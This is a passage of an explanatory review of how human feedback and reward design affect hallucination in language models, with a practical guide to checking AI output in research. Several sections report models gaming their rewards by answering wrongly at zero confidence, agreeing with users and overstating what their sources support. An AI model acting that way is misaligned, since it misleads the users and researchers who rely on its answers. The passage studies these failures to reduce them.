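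They then tried ten kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI rater's opinion, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that the majority vote was right on about 85% of the 280. When people also saw the AI rater's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much, which is a serious flaw because the rater is wrong on four in ten of these sentences.

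The benefit faded with practice until the evidence no longer helped raters, and the assistants that pushed a verdict made experienced raters less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the assistant as its raters improve. The experiment measured the accuracy of the ratings but did not test a model trained on them.

### AI critics and the errors they invent

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained with RLHF to point out faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT so that the location of each fault was known. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made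 by itself, contractors preferred the model-written critique to a human one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", the highest possible rating.

But the critic also reports bugs that don't exist. A rater who believes a false report may mark down a correct program, which adds an error to the labels. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, so the developer has to choose how many false alarms to accept. When contractors could edit or delete the critic's comments, the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and contained fewer invented ones.

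The inserted bugs also make critiques easier to judge when training the critic. A contractor comparing two critiques of ordinary code may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is justified, and may prefer the better-written critique. A contractor who inserted a bug knows of at least one fault and can check whether each critique mentions it. This method takes a lot of skilled work, and the artificial errors tend to be more severe and harder to spot than the ones people usually catch.

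### Correcting the preference labels

Developers can also repair preference pairs they already have. Factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), proposed by Chaduvula and colleagues in January 2026, does this with only a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer. It is simpler than earlier methods, which built new training signals. FactTune, by Tian and colleagues (2023), ranked answers with a factuality score, and FLAME (2024) used several training stages with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions.

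The label $h$ is 0 for a factual answer and 1 for a hallucinated one. If raters preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one, F-DPO swaps the two. In the invented example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\,]\bigr)$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the labels of the preferred and rejected answers after any swap. The margin $m$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the starting model did. If both answers have the same label, the formula is ordinary DPO. If only the rejected answer is hallucinated, the model must exceed an extra margin of $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 100.

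Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and $m$ has reached 40. Ordinary DPO then pushes with a strength of $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018, so training on that pair has almost stopped. F-DPO pushes with a strength of $\sigma(6)$, or 0.998, which is nearly full force. The ceiling that Huang and colleagues placed on the preference margin has the opposite effect. Because F-DPO keeps training on such pairs, it may raise the model's confidence on them, which a count of false answers doesn't measure.

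Chaduvula and colleagues built 45,000 training pairs from a public collection whose preferences came from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels, and a language model wrote extra false answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. The table shows hallucination rates on held-out questions. The researchers tested swapping by itself on five of the seven models.

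| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | 11.6% |

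Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. Swapping the labels led to less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all five models where the researchers tried it. The full method did better than ordinary DPO in every model, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before preference training.

The size of the gains is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. Its factuality scores also partly reflect whether an answer is appropriate. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, it scored an answer that agreed to write one 1 out of 10 and a refusal 9 out of 10. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on this judge, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general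 requests, hallucination rates differed from those of the starting models by two percentage points or less, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

Yes-or-no labels also discard information. An answer with one mistake gets the same label as an answer that is wrong throughout, and the labels can't show that a true statement is misleading.

### Separate rewards for wrong answers and abstentions

The reward in reinforcement learning can have more than two values. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p-1$ points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of threshold scoring for tests, and *TruthRL* uses it as a training reward with the threshold at 50%.

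The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If three answers are wrong and one abstains, the average is −0.75, so training encourages the abstention. If two are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.25, so training discourages abstaining on a question the model can evidently answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions score the same as wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers.

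Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Per hundred questions, models trained with TruthRL gave about four fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The drawback is greater when the model has to answer from memory. Across four sets of questions without web pages, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it declined to answer about two questions in three.

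A developer can change how often a model answers by changing the reward for abstaining. When abstaining is worth 0.5 points, answering has a higher expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above 75%. With this reward, Llama 3.1 got 50.5% of the CRAG questions right and 15.8% wrong. When abstaining is worth −0.5 points, the threshold falls to 25%, and the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong.

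The method depends on the checker that decides whether an answer is right. Wei and colleagues used a language model as the default checker. When they used a simple rule-based checker instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got practically none right. Fixed rules probably reject correct answers with unexpected wording. If the checker marks most attempts as wrong, the model does best by abstaining.

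The type of training also affected the error rate. Ordinary DPO left 43.7% of answers wrong. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered this to 29.5% by the third round, but the rate rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can instead let the model answer every question and pay it for stating how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

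$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.36. If it states 95%, it scores almost 1 when right but −0.90 when wrong, and the average drops to 0.24. If it states 30%, the average is 0.27. The average is therefore highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. With matching confidence, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An alternative answer with a 30% chance would average only 0.09.

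Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They compared RLCR with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, then tested the models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
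| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error, with accuracy about one point lower than under the right-or-wrong reward. The right-or-wrong reward also reduced the error on that task, but only because accuracy rose. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence rose from about 93% to 100% under that reward. The AUROC of 0.50 means that stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On other tasks, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse.

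RLCR requires questions with known answers because it checks the model's stated confidence against them, whereas the remedy by Leng and colleagues relies on a reward model's score. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is also still large, at 0.21. Because the model always answers, a user who ignores the stated confidence receives as many false statements as before.

### Reward schemes that pay for wrong answers

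The balance between the two parts of RLCR's reward matters because the Brier term alone would reward some deliberately wrong answers more than honest ones. Under that term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 points on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would lose nothing, because its confidence is perfectly accurate.

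Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn this. When they trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on calibration alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

Adding a reward for correctness helps only if the reward is large enough. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer, minus twice the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. If it has a probability $p$ of being right and reports that probability accurately, it scores $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model can then score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores zero. On a set of reading questions, accuracy under this scheme was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under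 a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues derived conditions that rule out this incentive. One is that at the lowest confidence, 0%, a right answer must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0. Doubling the penalty violates it, since a right answer then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0.

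Their theory also connects RLCR to threshold scoring. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold $t$, its RLCR reward equals its score under Kalai and colleagues' rule, averaged over every threshold with a weight of $2(1-t)$. This weighting emphasizes low thresholds, where the penalty for a wrong answer is small. Other weights tend to make models overconfident or underconfident. In the experiments, rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident models.

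One scheme met all the conditions for a sound incentive but still reduced accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 53% to 33%. All the models had about two to four billion parameters, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

### Whether verifiable rewards reduce hallucination

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and developers train many of them with verifiable rewards. Damani and colleagues write that these models tend to hallucinate more and be worse calibrated than base models, especially when the reward covers only correctness. They cite three reports from 2025, including one from OpenAI.

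TruthRL's control runs show how this can happen. The right-or-wrong reward in the table below depends on whether each answer matches a known correct one, so human preferences do not cause the change. The figures are averages over four sets of questions, before and after training.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7% → 28.6% | 61.4% → 70.6% | 15.9% → 0.8% |
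| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1% → 36.7% | 53.1% → 63.3% | 14.8% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with sources | 38.6% → 47.9% | 46.5% → 50.1% | 14.9% → 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with sources | 37.7% → 52.2% | 54.1% → 47.7% | 8.2% → 0.1% |

Right answers increased in every case, but wrong answers also increased in three of the four, because the models almost stopped abstaining. As a share of the questions that a model attempted, however, errors fell in three cases and rose by one percentage point in the other. Users who want an answer to every question are better off after this training, while those who would rather hear "I don't know" than get a false answer are usually worse off.

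Finished reasoning models also differ in how often they abstain. Wei and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on CRAG. The earlier model, o3, got 66.3% of questions right and 33.1% wrong, while the later one, GPT-5, got 67.0% right and 24.7% wrong. GPT-5 made fewer errors almost entirely because it declined to answer about 8% of questions, while o3 almost never declined. The comparison doesn't show which part of the models' training caused the difference.

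### Claims without an answer key

These rewards work for questions with a short known answer. A biography or a piece of medical advice may contain dozens of claims, and no reference text lists every acceptable version. A checker has to split the answer into claims, find evidence for each, and decide what to do when sources conflict or don't cover the claim. It must also check for omissions that make the answer misleading.

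The AI rater that Jain and colleagues built does much of this checking, and it was wrong on about one sentence in eight. That may be accurate enough for measuring a model, but if the rater's judgments were used as a reward, training could favour the kinds of false claim that it tends to accept. A strict checker instead teaches the model to avoid any claim that is hard to verify, including true and useful ones.

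Written rules can cover questions that have no answer key. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) describes the best-known example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. Rules make the developer's priorities explicit, and the developer can change the rules without collecting new ratings. But an AI judge without access to evidence can apply a rule against false statements only to errors it already recognises.

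Developers can also mix these methods. DeepSeek reported in 2026 that it combined written criteria with a small set of human annotations for its V4 model. Researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind took part in the work on TruthRL and on rater assistance, but that doesn't show that the companies' products use these methods.

### Whether comparison itself is at fault

The remedies so far either correct human preferences or replace them where an answer key exists. Cheng argues that the problem is asking people which answer is better. That question combines accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities, whose importance depends on the reader and the situation. A single choice loses most of this information but still reflects easily visible qualities, such as agreement with the user. Cheng adds that collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

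Cheng argues that asking what is wrong with an answer is different, because an error is either there or it isn't, and someone can check for it without weighing it against everything else. Prohibitions also accumulate, so each new one narrows the range of acceptable answers. Cheng presents no new experiments but cites studies in which models learned only from bad examples. In one, penalising wrong mathematical reasoning without reinforcing right reasoning worked as well as standard reinforcement learning.

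F-DPO supports part of this argument. It gets extra information by asking what is wrong, and that information reduced hallucination. But the method then records the answer in ordinary preference pairs, and swapping labels helped even when the rest of the training was plain DPO. At least some of the damage therefore came from what the comparisons recorded, and developers can repair it while still using comparisons. Shapira and colleagues took a similar approach when they derived a penalty on agreement, which adds one prohibition to a reward learned from preferences.

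The claim that errors are easy to verify holds better for Cheng's example, that Paris is not the capital of Germany, than for ordinary model output. Crowdworkers who could search the web still misjudged a quarter of the sentences that Jain and colleagues gave them. Raters will miss persuasive errors whether they are asked to list errors or to state a preference.

Rules against falsehood also don't ensure a useful answer, because a model trained only to avoid errors could satisfy them all by saying "I don't know." TruthRL came close to this with the rule-based checker, and Tan and colleagues' models went further when they were rewarded only for calibration. Both experiments needed a sufficiently reliable reward for correct answers.

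Cheng's evidence on sycophancy is weak. Cheng attributes lower sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude to Constitutional AI, citing Sharma and colleagues, but they found that both Claude models they tested were sycophantic. Anthropic had also trained those models with human feedback, so the results can't show what Constitutional AI's written principles achieve on their own.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone are hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes keeping preferences for those qualities while treating factual accuracy as a constraint. F-DPO already takes a similar approach. It trains the model to favour the factual answer when only one of two answers is labelled factual, and otherwise follows the original preference.

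## Using model output in research

A researcher who asks a model for help usually has no known answer to compare the output with, because finding the answer is the point of the research. The likely errors depend on the task, but parts of the output are still easy to check. For example, anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists or repeat a calculation.

| Task | Likely error | Check that catches it |
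|---|---|---|
| Finding literature | The paper doesn't exist, or the details are wrong | Open the paper itself |
| Supporting a claim | The source is real but doesn't support the claim | Find the passage |
| Summarizing a paper | The summary claims more than the paper does | Compare the conclusion with the paper's own wording |
| Analysing data | The code runs but answers a different question | Recompute the main numbers another way |
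| Testing an idea | The model agrees with the researcher | Ask before stating a view, then ask for evidence against it |

### References to papers that don't exist

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four online collections. Some real references always fail such a search because they are badly formatted or missing from the databases, so the researchers measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, a site for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, and by 0.27 points in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. The largest rise was 1.91 points, on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections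 gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few fake references. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew much faster than the share in which at least half had no match. Readers therefore can't assume that fake references appear only in obviously careless papers. Affected papers also tended to have senior authors who had published less than those on comparable papers, and people new to a subject are less likely to notice that a reference is wrong.

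A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. In one article, 18 of 30 references were fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

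The two audits imply very different rates for the same archive. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Much of the gap probably comes from the audits' methods. The *Lancet* audit checked only references that carried an identifier, such as a DOI, and many invented references may have none. *Practical Neurology* adds that the audit estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many it had missed, so its figure is best read as a minimum. The higher estimate assumes that ordinary errors and gaps in the databases stayed as common as before.

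Researchers in computing have found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 verified cases in 14 papers. One reference had the title and venue of a real paper but listed the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that real researchers named on invented titles in arXiv papers had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A reference therefore still needs checking when the author's name is familiar.

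Editors and moderators don't remove most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They compared 2,241 preprints with their journal versions and found that 85% of the suspect references remained, though some may be real works that the databases don't list. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the articles that the *Lancet* audit identified.

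Neither large audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference. Businesses that sell fake papers and authors who cheat could also have produced some of the invented references. But the rise in invented references followed the spread of language models, and Zhao and colleagues found more of them in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

### Real sources that don't support the claim

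Many assistants now search the web, which gives them real pages to cite, but they still produce some false addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so the pages had probably never existed.

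Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Together they invented links more than twice as often as the simpler search assistants (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' links and had the highest rate of all ten systems. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than most of the simpler assistants had.

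A working link is weak evidence for a claim, because the linked page may not support it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and used an AI judge to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

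Under this strict test, a claim failed if the judge was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, even if it applied only to the last one, so some failures may be badly placed citations. Researchers still face much the same problem in those cases, because the cited page doesn't show where the claim came from.

Models' citations became less reliable when they were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. They tested only two models this way, but a long list of sources doesn't show that a model has read them carefully.

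Some assistants open few of the documents they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined two current models as they wrote 65 reports each. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets, typically under 600 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two-thirds of its reports, each model opened none of the pages it cited. A snippet may contain a paper's main result but leave out the conditions under which it holds.

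### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Even a model that has the full text may leave out those conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

- It applies the result to a whole category of people or things, where the paper described a specific group.
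- It changes the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one sample becomes a standing fact.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for that group, and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

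Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of at least one of these kinds. Among summaries written in response to a simple request, the number was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full articles with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds grow faster than shares. Going from 20% to 65%, for example, multiplies the share by 3.25 but the odds by 7.4. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a press office might have been less careful.

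The headline rates include some mild changes. In the detailed breakdown for four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralized is identical to the number that switched from past to present tense for each prompt. Writing that surgery "is associated" with less cancer instead of "was associated" rarely misleads a specialist. Obscuring which patients a trial studied is more serious, and with the simple prompt this happened in 6.5% of Claude 2's summaries and 26.5% of LLaMA 2's.

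A similar problem appears when current systems combine many sources. They can present mixed or limited evidence as a firmer conclusion than it supports, which Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing. In their test, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents for each main claim in a report, and another looked for limits and contradictions. An AI judge then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On 65 questions about AI research, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's main claims scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

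In one such claim, a report stated that using three techniques together would keep a model from slowing down as it grew. The sources showed that each technique could reduce costs in some settings, but no source had tested them together. Other claims extended a result beyond the conditions of the experiment or described a partial solution as final.

These percentages work better as comparisons between systems than as exact error rates. When two people scored a sample of 73 claims, one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two people also disagreed with each other fairly often, since deciding whether a claim is too strong takes judgement.

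To catch this kind of error, a reader can write down who was studied, how many participants there were, how long the study lasted and what the comparison was, then check whether the summary's conclusion stays within those limits. The paper's limitations section often includes the conditions that a summary leaves out.

### Data analysis that runs but is wrong

Code written by a model can run without errors and still calculate the wrong quantity. Suppose a model analyses a trial with 200 patients, of whom 120 improved, 50 didn't and 30 dropped out. If the code silently removes incomplete records, the improvement rate is 120 out of 170, or 71%. Counting everyone who started gives 60%. Either figure can be appropriate, depending on whether the research question concerns patients who completed the trial or everyone who started it, but the output may look the same apart from the number.

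A quick test can miss errors in model output, as it did for evaluators in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. Checking only the difficult steps isn't enough either, because Zhou and colleagues found errors on easy tasks too. Neither study measured how often current models make mistakes in statistical analysis.

A better check is to repeat the calculation another way. In the example, a researcher could count the rows before and after each step and see that the number drops from 200 to 170. It also helps to run the code on ten invented records whose correct result is obvious, including one with a missing value. Asking the model whether its code is correct adds little, because the model may repeat the assumption that caused the error.

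### Agreement with the researcher's hypothesis

A researcher who tests an idea on a model often starts by explaining it, which reveals the answer they hope for. Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested sycophancy with general questions, arguments and opinions. Their results show the risk to a researcher, but they don't measure how often a model endorses a mistaken scientific hypothesis.

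The wording of a question can presuppose a conclusion even when the researcher states no opinion. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the question was which of two approaches "appears more promising and why". The model had to pick one and justify it, and it dropped qualifications in doing so. They based this on examples and didn't run a controlled comparison of wordings.

Suppose test scores rose by four points after a group of schools introduced a reading app. If a researcher asks a model, "My data suggest the app works. Does that make sense?", the wording invites agreement. Asking "Scores rose by four points after these schools introduced an app. What could explain this?" leaves room for other explanations, such as a new curriculum, an easier test or chance. The researcher can then ask what evidence would count against the app as the cause.

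A model that follows instructions will produce objections to a sound hypothesis as readily as to a poor one when asked for them, so the number of objections is not evidence of the hypothesis's quality. Each objection is a suggestion to investigate. Similarly, if the model withdraws an objection when a researcher pushes back, that doesn't show the objection was wrong. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, also warn that a model that appears to respond to correction may just be accommodating the user.

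### Why a good explanation is not evidence

Researchers might hope to notice errors by reading the model's reasoning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works with 301 people and three models. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right, without access to the model's internal probabilities.

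Participants separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated them better, at 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained some information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

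Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%). Experts would probably do better in their own field, but people often use a model to learn about a neighbouring field, where they know little more than the participants did.

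Phrases of doubt lowered readers' confidence. Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in cases selected because the wording matched the model's internal probability. Hedging can therefore be informative, but only if it matches that probability, and preference training can push a model to express high confidence even when the probability is low.

### Which errors human feedback can explain

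Human ratings could have contributed to several of these errors, but the evidence differs greatly from one to another.

| Error | Link to human feedback | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing arguments for wrong answers | Shown in a small model | Evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training on human votes, though the model saw little of the text |
| High stated confidence | Shown for preference training | Reward models favoured it, but the experiment didn't test human raters |
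| Agreement with the user | Shown in raters' choices, mixed in training | Raters favoured agreement, but preference training sometimes reduced sycophancy |
| A guess in place of "I don't know" | Plausible | Crowdworkers tested by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues preferred false answers, but right-or-wrong grading also rewards guessing |
| Overgeneralized summaries | Plausible | Peters and Chin-Yee propose it but didn't test it |
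| Invented references | Plausible | Tuned models invented more, but no experiment isolated the ratings |
| False statements about obscure facts | Mainly from elsewhere | Base models already make them, because such facts follow no pattern |
| Citing unread pages | Mainly from elsewhere | Depends on how the assistant searches and what it opens |
| Dead links to real pages | From elsewhere | The page has moved or gone offline |

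Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may mark down precise, hedged answers, so that models learn to make broad, confident statements. As support, they mention that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a preview version, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models, but a single model is weak evidence. Claude 2 counts against a simple version of the explanation, because Anthropic trained it with human feedback and its summaries were no broader than the originals.

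Researchers who use a model have to make the same checks whatever the cause of its errors, though the cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the model.

### Whether prompts, tools and second models help

Asking for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. The gap between how often DeepSeek and the original abstracts drew broad conclusions rose from 26 to 67 percentage points. The gap rose from 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat websites don't let users change it.

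Instructions to match claims to the evidence work better when the model also has the full text of the documents it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues had two models rewrite their own reports with the instructions, the full text, or both. The table shows the share of materially misleading claims.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
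| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Supplying the papers and asking for careful claims therefore removed more than half of the problem, but between one in eight and one in four claims were still affected. When the same group asked models to revise a report without new material, scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 points when the models had the full documents. Asking a model to "check your work" is unlikely to help much if it has nothing to check the work against.

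Automatic tools can remove dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests whether a web address works, and the share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. A smaller model used the same program badly and kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program doesn't test whether a page supports the claim it is cited for.

Tools that check whole references raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as wrong authors or an untraceable title. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33. The test covered three documents, so the rates could differ for other documents. These tools can show a researcher where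 to look first, but a reference that passes still needs checking.

A second model can also help find sources, though it makes its own mistakes. *CiteGuard* (2025) describes a system that searches for the paper a passage originally cited. It found that paper up to 68.1% of the time, close to people's 69.2%. Some misses may not be errors, because another paper can fit the passage equally well. Still, agreement between two models is weak confirmation, because they may have learned the same misconception or read the same misleading page.

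A second model is more useful for finding evidence than for giving a verdict. Jain and colleagues found that people judged difficult claims best when they saw quoted evidence without the AI's opinion. A researcher can ask a second model to locate the passages that support and limit a claim, then read those passages in the original source.

### A checking procedure

1. Ask neutrally before stating a view. Use a new conversation, and turn off memory and user profiles if the product allows it.
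2. Ask for evidence against the first answer, and for explanations it left out. Treat these as leads to check.
3. Open every source, and compare its title, authors, year and venue with the reference. If the page doesn't load, search for the exact title before deciding that the work doesn't exist.
4. Find the passage that supports each claim. Check that it covers the same people, conditions and period, and that it is as certain as the claim. Read the surrounding text for limits.
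5. Recompute the numbers from the original data or from the paper's tables, and count how many records each step of the analysis uses.
6. Give no weight to fluency, length or stated confidence. A claim that rests only on these is still unchecked.
7. Record the model, its version, the date, the prompt and whether it could search. Developers change products without changing their names, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so the same question may get a different answer a week later.

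The third step takes time, and it is tempting to check only a sample. Suppose a draft has 40 references and two are fabricated. A researcher who opens ten at random misses both if both are among the 30 left unopened. The chance is 30/40 for the first and then 29/39 for the second:

$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{29}{39} \approx 0.56$$

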